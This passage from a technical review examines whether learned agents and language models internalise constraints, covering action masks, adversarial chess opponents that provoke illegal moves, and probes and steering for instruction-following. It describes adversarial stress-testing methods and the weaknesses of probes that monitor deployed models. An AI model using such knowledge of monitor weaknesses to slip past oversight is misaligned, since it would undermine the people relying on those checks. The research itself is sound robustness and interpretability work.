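Masking prevented suppression, but the masked networks showed little sign of having learned which actions were valid. Zabounidis and colleagues measured the correlation between a network's activations in states where an action was valid and in states where it was not. This correlation stayed at about 0.8 or higher throughout training in masked networks, but fell to about 0.3 for "descend" in unmasked ones.

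The masked networks' action scores showed the same problem. Early in training, the networks gave "descend" a probability of 30–50% in states where it was invalid, before the mask was applied to those scores. When the researchers took away the true mask after training, the largest network's return on Craftax fell from 45.6 to −0.9, and the returns of two other designs also fell to −0.9. In MiniHack, where every masked agent had scored at least 0.9 out of 1, returns fell to between 0.1 and 0.3.

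*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, the game on which Craftax-Classic is based. A player in Crafter has nine health points, earns 1 for each new achievement and loses 0.1 for each health point lost, so a return of −0.9 means that the player died without achieving anything. An agent choosing actions at random in Crafter averaged 2.1. The masked agents may have done worse because they kept choosing an invalid action. Such an action usually changes nothing, so the network would receive much the same input on the next turn and could choose the action again until the player died.

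It is not entirely clear what mask these agents had in the test. Zabounidis and colleagues list the scores under "predicted" masks, but the agents had no trained predictor to supply them. Elsewhere they say the masks were removed and attribute the collapse to the missing predictor, so the agents probably chose among all the actions. If an untrained predictor had supplied the mask, it could have blocked useful actions more or less at random, and the collapse would be poor evidence about what the network had learned. The 30–50% probability of descending in the wrong place does not depend on which mask the agents had in the test.

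The correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a network's activations are (10, 0, 1) when an action is valid and (10, 0, −1) when it is not. These activations have a correlation of 0.985, but a linear probe could distinguish them perfectly using the last number. A masked network might therefore contain decodable information about validity that its action scores do not use. Training a probe on the frozen network would test this.

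### Training a network to predict validity

Zabounidis and colleagues addressed this problem by training the network to predict which actions are valid while it learns to play, a method they call feasibility classification. For each action, a small linear classifier uses the network's features to estimate the probability that the action is valid. The handwritten rules supply the training labels. Training also adjusts the network to make validity easier to read from its features, which training an ordinary probe does not do. Researchers have similarly tried training a chess network jointly with a board probe.

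When deployed, the agent can build its own mask by removing every action whose estimated probability of being valid is 50% or less. The most successful version of the training weighted each action by how much a mistake about it would change the agent's choice, because a mistake about an action the agent was about to choose matters much more than one about an action it would have ignored. The table shows the average returns on Craftax for that version and for the agents without a classifier.

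| Training | Mask in the test | Simple network | Recurrent network | Hybrid network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | None | 26.9 | 36.7 | 43.9 |
| True mask | True mask | 30.4 | 38.3 | 45.6 |
| True mask | True mask removed | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| True mask and classifier | True mask | 28.7 | 38.1 | 48.8 |
| True mask and classifier | Network's own prediction | 28.6 | 36.4 | 43.2 |

The classifier lowered the correlation between activations in valid and invalid states to about 0.4 and prevented the collapse in all three designs. In the hybrid network, the largest of the three, replacing the true mask with the predicted one lowered the return by 5.6 points, or about 11%. The loss was smaller in the other two. A simpler training method, which concentrated on hard cases but ignored their effect on the agent's choices, did much worse. The hybrid network trained that way scored only 21.2 with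 its own predicted mask.

Two of the three networks with predicted masks scored slightly lower than the same designs trained without any mask, so an agent that has had time to recover from suppression can do about as well as one with a learned mask. The learned mask still helps the agent avoid the long period of suppression and gives engineers an explicit prediction to inspect. Classification also raised the hybrid network's return when the true mask was available, but it did not help the other two designs on Craftax.

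Agents seem to learn which actions are valid from the labels, not from the mask. In a separate comparison, Zabounidis and colleagues trained the classifier in an agent without a mask, and it predicted validity with 99% accuracy, no worse than when the agent trained with the true mask.

### Other agents trained with masks

Huang and Ontañón had earlier removed the mask from trained agents and seen a much smaller decline. Their agents played a simple strategy game in which a worker gathers resources and carries them to a base. The agent first has to select a unit by its square on the map, and on the largest map only about two of the 576 squares held a unit it could use. Agents trained and tested with a mask earned a return of 40 on every map.

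| Map size | Return without the mask | Selections of a square with no usable unit, per game |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10×10 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16×16 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24×24 | 17.4 | 150 |

Huang and Ontañón concluded that the agents could still behave somewhat usefully. They did far better than agents trained with penalties for invalid actions, which never averaged more than 1 on the three larger maps. But a game lasted at most 200 steps, so on those maps the agents without a mask wasted most of their turns. They had not reliably learned which squares they could select.

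The two studies are therefore more consistent than they appear from their returns. A wasted turn does little harm in a game where the opponent's units stand still and the worker needs no food, but it can be fatal in Craftax. Huang and Ontañón's mask was also incomplete, covering the choice of unit and the target of an attack but not details such as the direction of a move, so the agents could still learn from some invalid actions during training.

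In *Diagnosing Constraint Awareness for Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning in MEC*, Sayegh, Al Housseini and colleagues tested whether masked agents cope worse than penalized ones when the conditions for validity change. Their agents assigned computing tasks from moving vehicles to roadside servers, and an assignment was invalid if the server lacked the capacity. One agent trained with a mask that removed invalid assignments, and the other with penalties for choosing them. The masked agent learned faster and earned more reward, about 280 compared with 240–250.

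Sayegh and colleagues then divided the same total capacity among more servers than the agents had seen in training, which left each server with less room. The share of tasks accepted fell more sharply for the masked agent than for the unmasked one. In an analysis of how much each input influenced the agents' choices, capacity and the other inputs that determine validity accounted for 51.9% of the influence in the masked agent and 59.7% in the unmasked one. This gap is small relative to the variation in the measurements, and the analysis examined inputs, not the network's activations. Although the unmasked agent had learned more about the constraint, it still chose an invalid action about 3% of the time at the end of training, so it could not be relied on to obey the constraint.

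The network in MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, apparently learned which moves are legal from masked play. MuZero plans by searching through sequences of moves with a learned model of the game. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, had a simulator and could mask illegal moves at every position in the search. MuZero can check the rules only in the real position, so it masks illegal moves there but not deeper in the search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) states that this works because the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games.

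The likely reason is that MuZero uses the mask differently in training. Its network learns to match how often the search tried each move from the real position, and the search never tries an illegal move there. In the three-action example, suppose those frequencies are 0.9, 0 and 0.1, while the network predicts 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The update changes the scores in proportion to the differences, 0.235, −0.245 and 0.010. This lowers the illegal move's score, which the masked policy gradient left unchanged. A network can therefore learn about validity from a mask if training compares its unmasked predictions with masked choices.

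Huang and Ontañón tried something similar with policy gradients. Their agents chose actions with the mask, but the update used the unmasked probabilities. The agents did well on most maps, but their behaviour changed much more abruptly from one update to the next. On the largest map they needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for agents with ordinary masking. Getting a network to learn from the mask in this way may make training less stable.

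Schrittwieser and colleagues give only indirect evidence for their remark about illegal moves. MuZero matched AlphaZero's playing strength, so any illegal moves in its search cannot have done much harm. But a program can play well even if its search sometimes considers an illegal move, especially when a mask prevents it from playing one.

The network's internal representation of the position also becomes less accurate as it looks further ahead. Guei, Ju and colleagues (*Demystifying MuZero Planning*, 2024) trained smaller versions of MuZero with a decoder that turned their internal states back into pictures of the board. In Go and Gomoku, the pictures were accurate a few moves ahead but blurry after 20. They were also less accurate for positions from early in training, which differed from those the finished network usually encountered. Planning made up for many of these errors, and the programs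 still played well. Guei and colleagues did not measure legality, but a network with an inaccurate representation of the board may also misjudge which moves are legal.

### Finding the errors in a learned mask

Unlike a true mask, a learned one can block a valid action or let an invalid one through. When only five to eight of 43 actions are valid at a time, 99% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because labeling every action invalid would already be 81–88% accurate. If errors were independent, 99% accuracy on each action would also make the whole mask correct in only about 65% of states (0.99^43).

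Average accuracy also hides errors about actions that are rarely valid. The player is seldom on a staircase, so a predictor that never allowed "descend" would almost always be right about that action, but an agent using it could never leave the first floor. Zabounidis and colleagues recommend prioritizing accuracy on rarely valid actions because these are the most vulnerable to suppression.

The Craftax returns are little help in judging how often a mask allows invalid actions. Most invalid actions in the game do nothing, so an agent that takes one usually loses only a turn, and it could score 43.2 even if it took them fairly often. An agent with access to someone's files might do permanent damage the first time its mask wrongly allowed a deletion. A designer could require a 95% predicted probability that an action is valid, instead of 50%, before allowing it. This would let fewer invalid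 actions through but block more valid ones.

Because a learned mask predicts the validity of each action separately, engineers can compare its predictions with the true rules in a simulation and list the errors. They should count wrongly allowed and wrongly blocked actions separately, and include enough states in which rare actions are valid. Zabounidis and colleagues also suggest correcting particular mistakes while the agent is in use. For example, if the predictor often allowed the agent to descend before it had killed eight monsters, an engineer could add a check for that condition.

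Such an audit needs a source of correct answers. If a program can supply them with little computation while the agent is working, that program makes a better mask than a learned one. A learned mask is most useful when the answers are available in a simulation but not in the real world, as is often true for robots. The audit then covers only simulated states. Zabounidis and colleagues' agents also trained under the true mask, so a mistake by the predicted mask could lead them into situations they had never encountered, where the predictor may also be less accurate. Probes that monitor deployed language models have a similar weakness, and often no program can supply the correct answers.

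## Whether legal play survives unfamiliar positions and hostile opponents

A network that handles 99% of ordinary inputs correctly may still fail when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Chess is good for studying this because the opponent chooses half the moves and a simple program can check whether each reply is legal.

The relevant property is soundness. Let s be a history of moves, W(s) the set of legal next moves, and m(s) the move the network plays. The network is sound if m(s) belongs to W(s) for every legal history s after which a legal move exists. A single counterexample, however rare, disproves soundness. Soundness doesn't require variety, so a network that always played the alphabetically first legal move would be sound.

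### What a learner can get from valid examples

A network trained on legal games gets no examples of moves labelled illegal. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) explains a theorem, proved by E. Mark Gold in 1967, about learners that receive only valid examples. Here a language is any set of sequences, such as all the legal games under some set of rules. The learner receives valid sequences one at a time and guesses the language after each one. It succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point on.

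Suppose the candidate rules are "a game lasts at most n moves", for every number n, and "a game may have any length". A teacher shows games of up to 10 moves until the learner settles on a limit of 10, then adds games of 11 moves until it settles on 11, and so on. A learner that revises its guess forever never settles on the rule that allows any length. If it stops revising, the teacher can keep showing games from a rule that differs from its guess. So no learner can identify every rule on the list.

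Johnson stresses that the theorem applies to collections of languages, not single ones. It rules out a method that would learn every set of rules in a collection like the one above from valid examples alone. It doesn't rule out a network that has learned the exact rules of chess, since even a learner that always guesses "chess" has trivially learned chess.

Producing valid sequences is easier than identifying the rules. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that one algorithm can produce valid sequences for any list of candidate languages, if each is infinite. After finitely many examples, everything it produces is new and valid. But the algorithm may achieve this by drawing on an ever narrower part of the language, and it has no way to determine when all its further output will be valid.

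In a game, the opponent decides part of the sequence, so the learner can't stay within a narrow part of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two candidate languages that both contain every string beginning with "a". One also contains the odd-length strings beginning with "b", and the other contains the even-length ones. An adversary can show the learner any number of strings beginning with "a" and then ask it to continue a string that begins with "b". Whichever length the learner chooses, the adversary can say the other language was the true one. A chess opponent can do something similar by leading the game into positions that were rare in the training games.

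The number of examples needed can also be impractical. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title, found that the number is infeasible even for regular languages, those that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check.

For context-free languages, a richer class that includes much of the syntax of programming languages, no program can calculate a sufficient number of examples for every pair of candidates. The proof turns any computer program into two languages that share exactly 2ᵗ strings if the program stops after t steps. A learner that has seen all the shared strings and no others has no safe new string to produce, so it needs more than 2ᵗ examples. Calculating the number needed would therefore reveal whether the program ever stops, which is impossible to determine in general. *On the Sample Complexity of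 Language Generation in the Limit with Noise* (2026) shows that the obstacle remains when some of the examples are wrong.

These theorems concern worst cases over whole collections of rules, so researchers have to test a particular chess network to find out whether it is sound.

### Why next-move accuracy can mislead

Counting how often a network's next move is legal is an obvious but weak test, because a program with no information about the board can score highly. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a simplified version of Connect Four. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that always gives each column a probability of one seventh predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

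Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. Their compression test takes two histories that lead to the same position and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes histories that lead to different positions and checks whether the network separates them correctly. A continuation counts as allowed if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1%.

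They also tested detours, in which they replaced some of a network's moves with other legal ones and let it continue. The table shows the results of randomly chosen detours for the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained.

| Measure | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression score (best is 1) | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction score, share of true differences found | 0.27 | 1.00 |
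| Fully legal games, no detours | 100% | 100% |
| Fully legal games, 1% of moves replaced | 66% | 99% |
| Fully legal games, 10% of moves replaced | 5% | 97% |

The compression score of zero may overstate how poorly the championship network tracks the board. One disagreement among 30 sampled continuations is enough to fail a position, and a network that imitates strong players may favor different moves after different openings even if it represents the same board. The detours are better evidence because a failure there is an actual illegal move. They show that the network plays legally in games it would generate itself but makes illegal moves in games that others can force on it.

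Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. A network trained on shortest routes almost always predicted a legal turn, and a probe could read the taxi's location with 91% accuracy. But when detours replaced 10% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, the share of valid rides fell from 99% to 6%. A network trained on random walks still completed 51% of rides when such detours replaced 75% of its turns.

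Random training data therefore seems to protect a network against disturbances. But these disturbances only take the network away from familiar sequences and are not chosen to expose its mistakes.

### Opponents that search for an illegal reply

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, András Balogh and Márk Jelasity built opponents that look for positions where a chess network makes an illegal move. They trained 24 networks, one for each combination of six game collections and four training methods. Three collections held random legal games. Of the other three, one held high-quality games, another held games by the chess program Stockfish against other programs, and the third held games that people played on the website Lichess. No game was longer than 150 moves, counting each player's turn as one move.

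The standard recipe trains the network to predict the next symbol in a game record. A second recipe trains it to give every legal option equal probability, so that it can distinguish an illegal move from one that is merely bad. The other two recipes are versions of these in which a linear board probe is trained together with the network.

The opponent plays White and makes only legal moves. For each move it could make, the strongest version of the opponent checks the highest probability the network would give to any illegal reply, then plays the move where that probability is greatest. If White had three legal moves and the most probable illegal replies to them had probabilities of 0.1%, 2% and 30%, the opponent would play the third. If the network's most probable reply is still legal, the game continues and the opponent searches again on its next turn. The attack succeeds if the network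 makes an illegal move or signals the end of the game too early.

On games outside their training data, the networks trained on the three largest collections made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. The standard network trained on ten million random games did so 99.86% of the time, but a hostile opponent got it to make an illegal move in 97.2% of games started from 1,000 ten-move openings.

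Even if a network's moves are legal 99.9% of the time, its chance of making 70 legal moves in a row is only about 93%, assuming errors are independent. The attacked games were shorter, averaging 51.5 moves after the opening, about 26 of them by the network. At its normal error rate of 0.14% per move, the network would have made at least one illegal move in about 4% of these games. The opponent sought out positions where errors occur, which raised the rate to nearly 4% per reply, about 27 times the normal level.

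These failures included illegal moves in 44.5% of the games and wrongly ending the game in 50.2%. The published breakdown doesn't classify the failures in another 2.5%. None of the random games in the network's training data ended early, so it did not copy that mistake from them. Even if only the illegal moves count, the error rate per reply was about 12 times the normal rate.

Balogh and Jelasity also tried a variant that maximises the combined probability of illegal replies instead of the probability of the most likely one. The table shows its results against the six networks trained with the standard recipe.

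| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games | Attacked games in which the network failed |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 99.4% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.40% | 100% |
| 8 million Stockfish | 99.77% | 64.4% |
| 16 million Lichess | 99.85% | 48.1% |

The network trained on ten million random games and the one trained on the Lichess games have almost the same legal-move rate, but one fails about twice as often as the other under attack. So the average rate is a poor guide even to which network is harder to break.

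This attack requires the network's probabilities and a program that implements the rules. It took about 29 seconds per game on a single graphics processor. An opponent that plays random legal moves needs no access to the network, yet it still made the network trained on ten million random games fail in 67.3% of games. Those games lasted about twice as long. Letting the network choose at random among its four most likely symbols helped little, and the strongest opponent still succeeded in 95.8% of games.

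The strongest opponent provoked errors about how pieces move more often than the weaker opponents did. These errors included moving a blocked or pinned piece. Gaps in a set of local pattern detectors could produce such errors, but Balogh and Jelasity did not trace the errors to particular neurons.

### Random openings and long games

The Lichess network's relative success could mean that it had learned the rules better or that its games stayed close to familiar ones. To find out, Balogh and Jelasity replaced the openings from training games with random legal moves. The table shows how often the standard Lichess network failed.

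| Opponent | Opening from training games | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the likeliest illegal reply | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| Plays random legal moves | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |

The increase supports their explanation that the network's strong tendency to play good moves had kept its games to familiar positions. A later start also brings the game closer to the 150-move limit of the training data, so game length may explain some of the increase.

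Playing well can also hide illegal moves by ending the game sooner. After familiar openings, the standard Lichess network's games against the random player lasted only 50 more moves on average, probably because it often won quickly. The Lichess network trained to treat all legal moves equally played longer games, since its training did not favor winning moves. Its games lasted 132 more moves on average, and it failed in 91.4% of them.

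Many of the networks suddenly became very unreliable after move 150, especially those trained on large collections of games to treat all legal moves equally. Their high failure rates are therefore misleading, because they don't show how long the networks lasted before failing. Among the networks trained on ten million random games, the one trained to treat all legal moves equally failed in 99.2% of games against the strongest opponent, slightly more than the standard network, but it lasted 81 moves on average rather than 51.5.

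Balogh and Jelasity took the sudden failure as a sign that the networks do not use an abstract board that is independent of the game's length. The cause may be simpler, because their networks learn a separate vector for each place in the text, and training never adjusts the vectors for places beyond the longest game. One of the maze networks, Stan, had the same weakness. When Balogh and Jelasity repeated the study with 24 networks based on the LLaMA design, which encodes the relative distance between places instead, some could make legal moves beyond move 150. These networks were no sounder overall. From familiar openings, the strongest opponent led the standard Lichess version to make an illegal move in 65.9% of games.

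### Whether the board reading drives the move

If a network uses an internal board to choose moves, an opponent that corrupts this board should cause illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity built an opponent that plays whichever legal move most increases the error of a linear board probe. It made the probe less accurate, but it got the standard network trained on ten million random games to make an illegal move only 54.1% of the time, less often than an opponent that played at random.

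The illegal moves it provoked mostly did not follow from the probe's mistakes, since the board that the probe read usually contained enough information to show that the move was illegal. Only 14.4% of that network's illegal moves would have been legal on the probe's board, compared with 2.3% for the standard Lichess network with a jointly trained probe.

They also compared how sensitive the probe and the move predictor are to changes in the final activations. For each, they calculated the small change that would increase its error fastest. If both relied on the same information, the two changes should point in similar directions. The average cosine between them was between 0 and 0.034 in all 24 networks, which corresponds to an angle of 88 to 90 degrees. In a simplified case, the activation is a pair of numbers, and the move depends on the first while the probe's reading of the board depends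 on the second. Editing the second number would then change the reading but not the move.

Probes trained jointly with the networks on the largest collections read the board almost perfectly, but the network trained on ten million random games still failed in 97.6% of games, compared with 97.2% without the joint probe. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards they extracted play no causal role in most of the networks' predictions.

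That conclusion seems to conflict with Karvonen's chess edits, which changed the moves of a network trained on the same collection of Lichess games. The results probably differ because Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer, while the earlier chess and Othello edits worked much better in the middle layers than in the last one.

One would therefore expect the nearly perpendicular directions if the network used its board earlier and the last layer only kept a copy. They are good evidence that an engineer could not prevent illegal moves by correcting the board in the last layer, but they provide little evidence about whether the middle layers use a board. Balogh and Jelasity could have tested this by moving their probes to the middle layers and editing the board there. Joint training has the same limitation, since it rewards the network for having an accurate board in the last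 layer but not for using it to choose a move.

### A network that sees the whole board

Networks that receive only a list of moves have to reconstruct the position before they can apply the rules. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) instead gave their network a one-line text description of the current position, including every piece, whose turn it is and which castling moves remain possible. They trained it on about 525 million positions, each labelled with the move Stockfish rated best.

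The training data excluded every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. The network was therefore not trained on any position with, for example, three white queens. The table compares how often the network played a legal move in unfamiliar positions with how often it chose Stockfish's top move.

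| Positions | Legal move | Stockfish's top move |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starts, with the back row shuffled | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Starts with fewer limits on the shuffling | 97.0% | 22.8% |
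| Up to 15 knights and four rooks for White | 90.2% | 2.0% |

In the last row, with so many knights on the board, the network almost never chose Stockfish's move, but nine out of ten of its moves were legal. It had evidently learned something about how pieces move that doesn't depend on recognising a familiar position or a good plan.

The shuffled starting positions are much weaker evidence, because the pawns stand in their usual places and an ordinary pawn advance is legal however the pieces behind them are arranged. Mészáros and colleagues list the network's choices in the 959 Chess960 starts, and 851 of them were such pawn advances. Of the other 108 choices, 74 were legal knight moves and 34 were illegal. The network's overall rate of legal moves was 96.5%, but it failed in 31% of the cases where it did not choose an ordinary pawn advance.

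In the 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles, the network made only four illegal moves, and each one moved a pinned piece. Pinned pieces appeared in 342 of the puzzles, so the error rate was 1.2% in those and zero in the rest. Whether a pinned piece can legally make a move depends on whether the move would leave the king in check, as well as on how that piece moves.

The network also played complete games, in which 99.92% of its moves were legal in standard chess, 99.36% in Chess960, and 95.96% in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. Its opponents were trying to win, not to provoke illegal moves.

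### Why the two studies disagree

Mészáros and colleagues see strong evidence that their network applies the rules of chess to new situations, while Balogh and Jelasity found no sound network among their 24. Part of the difference comes from the input. A network given the position directly can't lose track of a piece, whereas one given a list of moves can make an illegal move because of an error many moves earlier. However, the network given the position directly can't detect whether a position has occurred before, so people and programs on Lichess could easily draw against it by repeating positions.

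The two studies also changed the inputs in different ways. Extra queens make a position strange but keep the input's format and length close to those seen in training. Random openings change the whole sequence from which a network must work out the board, and games beyond move 150 require it to use parts of the input it has never used.

The studies also measured different things, since one mostly scored single moves and the other scored whole games. Mészáros and colleagues found a legal-move rate of 97.2% for positions with extra pieces. If errors were independent, a model with that rate would have a 63% chance of making at least one illegal move in a game where it made 35 moves, even without a hostile opponent.

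The studies differ most in whether they tested average or worst-case performance. Mészáros and colleagues chose strange positions without regard to where their network was weak. Balogh and Jelasity's opponent used the network's probabilities to find its weak points, and could try again on every turn. Nobody appears to have run such an opponent against a network that receives the board position as input. The four errors suggest that creating pins would be a good strategy for that opponent. If it could keep the network's error rate at 1.2% per move, it would cause an illegal move in about a third of games where the network makes 35 moves.

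The share of attacked games without a violation is more relevant to an engineer who needs a constraint to hold, although even a perfect score would cover only the attacks that someone had tried. An action mask would prevent illegal moves in chess, but few instructions in ordinary language can be turned into a mask, so following them depends much more on how the agent interprets them.

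## Instructions and obligations inside language models

When a language model breaks an instruction, its activations may no longer represent the instruction by the time it answers, or they may still represent it but with little effect on the output. If the instruction is missing, someone has to supply it again, but if it is present, strengthening its representation might be enough. Researchers mostly study this with rules simple enough for a program to check, such as avoiding commas or recalling a word from a list.

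### Predicting whether a model will comply

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, trained linear probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would follow an instruction. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen compliant answer above a randomly chosen non-compliant one. Guessing gives 0.5. At the answer's first token (a word or part of one), the probes scored 0.74 to 0.88 on tasks they had not been trained on, so compliance was fairly predictable before the model had written most of the answer.

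The probes did little better than guessing on types of instruction missing from their training. For example, a probe trained on bans on certain words might still work when the essay topic is new, but fail when the instruction is a limit on length. A developer therefore could not expect a probe trained on harmless formatting rules to predict whether an agent will obey a rule about deleting files.

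Steering along the probe's direction raised compliance by 2 to 6 percentage points. Heo and colleagues also found that the direction was more related to the phrasing of the prompt than to the difficulty of the task or the instruction. The direction may therefore help predict compliance by reflecting how well a prompt's wording suits the model, without representing the rule itself.

### Steering in place of a written instruction

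A more direct way to look for a rule is to compare a model's activations with and without the rule in the prompt. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) paired requests with copies that added an instruction, such as to answer in lowercase. It used the average difference between the two versions' activations at the last token as a direction for the instruction.

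They then added this direction to the activations at one layer while the model answered requests without the instruction. For rules about format, they adjusted the strength for each activation. For example, if activations usually had a value of 8 along the direction when the instruction was present, and the current one had a value of 3, they added 5. For rules about length, they tried several fixed strengths.

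When the prompt omitted the instruction, answers without steering met the format rules about 10% of the time, partly because some answers happen to contain no commas. Steering raised this to about 30% in all four models tested. When the prompt included the instruction, the models followed it 60–90% of the time, and steering notably improved this in only two of them. Steering with the direction therefore reproduced some of the instruction's effect, but was much less effective than the written instruction.

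*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with newer models and several ways of choosing the direction. The researchers derived the directions from 1,014 questions and tested them on 1,014 others, using five rules: write in lowercase, use one sentence, avoid commas, end with a question, and end with the exact words "Hope this helps!" To count as a success, an answer also had to be coherent and address the question. The table shows the average success rates.

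| Model | No steering or instruction | Best steering method | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5% | 28.0% | 90.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.5% | 34.0% | 89.9% |

Steering worked better for lowercase than for most other rules, and no method produced the fixed ending. Lowercase applies to every word, so constant steering can help throughout the answer. The fixed ending requires particular words at a particular point. A written instruction stays in the prompt, where attention heads can access it again when the answer is about to end, but an averaged direction may not preserve its exact words. Many permissions, such as a rule that protects one folder, are similarly specific.

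Cai and colleagues also tested whether agents could recognise when to use a tool. An agent had to call the right tool, ask for a missing detail, or decline if no available tool could do the job. Qwen3-8B chose correctly 42.0% of the time with the best steering method and 40.5% with a written instruction. The test then supplied the missing detail or tool so that the agent could go ahead. The model got both the initial choice and the later call right 16.25% of the time with the same steering method and 24.5% with the written instruction. Steering could have caused this gap if it kept pushing the model to ask or decline after the missing detail or tool had been supplied.

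### Recovering an obligation from a wrong answer

These steering experiments test whether a direction can replace an instruction. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, studied what a model's activations still encode when it has been given an obligation and answers wrongly. They call a failure legible if a linear probe can recover the right answer from those activations.

Each prompt pairs eight names with eight obligations drawn from a pool of 25 words. In an invented example, the list might begin "baker: sweep", "pilot: paint", "nurse: count". After the list, the prompt has 64 random tokens, which make the list harder to recall, and a final line that reads "The task for pilot is:". The correct answer is "paint", and the model's answer is whichever word in the pool it ranks highest. The probe reads the activations at the last token and picks from the same pool. If the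 model answers "count" but the probe picks "paint", the probe has recovered the obligation that the model failed to give.

Because the pairs change at random on every trial, neither the model nor the probe can rely on a learned pair such as "pilot" and "paint". Guessing from the whole pool of obligations would be right 4% of the time. Ravulapalli and colleagues used a stricter baseline of 12.5%, the success rate of guessing among the eight obligations in the prompt.

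The study tested 16 models with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters. It trained the probe on one set of trials, chose the layer on a second, and measured accuracy on a third. Two models made too few mistakes for a reliable estimate. In the other 14, when the model answered wrongly, the probe identified the right obligation about 32% of the time on average, compared with a baseline of 12.5%. This accuracy ranged from 65% in OPT-1.3B to below the baseline in the two smallest models.

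A probe might have succeeded by picking a recent or prominent word from the list. To test this, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list fixed and asked about each of the eight names. The probe's answer tended to change with the name, and its accuracy averaged 37 percentage points above the baseline. The probe was therefore detecting which obligation went with the name in the question.

Disagreement between the probe and the model also helped to detect wrong answers. It raised the AUROC by 0.079 over the model's own confidence, but by only 0.025 over a measure of how widely the model spread its probability among the obligations, and the smaller gain was statistically uncertain. A monitor could calculate the spread without reading activations.

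### Steering towards the recovered obligation

The probe's reading also gives an engineer something to steer towards. In the example, the model answers "count" and the probe reads "paint". The repair then works as follows:

1. **Check for disagreement.** The two answers differ, so the procedure continues. If they had matched, it would have left the activations alone.
2. **Find the direction.** Subtract the average activation for "count" in the training trials from the average for "paint". If these averages are (5, 1) and (2, 5), the difference is (−3, 4), which has a length of 5.
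3. **Set the strength.** Suppose the current activation is (4, 3), which also has a length of 5. The edit is half as long as the activation, so it is (−1.5, 2).
4. **Run the remaining layers.** The activation becomes (2.5, 5). If later layers produce "count" when the first number is larger and "paint" when the second is, the model now answers "paint".

This procedure doesn't use the correct answer, so if the model had been right and the probe wrong, the same steps would have pushed the model towards a mistake. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested the repair on eight models, using six pairs and 256 code-like tokens in place of the random ones. The last column gives the results of steering towards the correct obligation instead of the probe's reading.

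| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers kept | Wrong answers repaired with the correct target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 93% | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3% | 69.3% | 65% | 79% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 89% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 29% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 31% | 64% | 94% |
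| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 86% | 18% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7% | 90.7% | 38% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 94% | 100% |

Accuracy rose by 0.168 on average. Random directions of the same length corrected only 2–18% of wrong answers, so the gain came from that particular direction rather than from disturbance alone. This is good evidence that later layers respond to the obligation the probe detects.

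The average comes mostly from models that failed often. Qwen2.5-14B was already right 89% of the time. The edit fixed about six of every 100 answers and broke about five. An engineer steering a model that usually obeys would face the same problem, because most of the answers the probe could misread are already correct.

The last column separates two causes of failure. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, steering towards the correct obligation repaired 94% of wrong answers, so probe errors explain most of the shortfall. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even steering towards the correct obligation repaired only 18%, so the edited layer had little control over the answer. In four other small models, steering repaired at most 18.9% of wrong answers when Ravulapalli and colleagues did not choose the layer and strength separately for each model.

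They also tried a reminder in words, adding a statement of the decoded pair to the prompt just before the question. In separate runs on six of the eight models, this raised accuracy by 20.5 percentage points on average, but it lowered accuracy by 5.3 points in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which had been right 94% of the time without it.

### Obligations that change or apply only in some places

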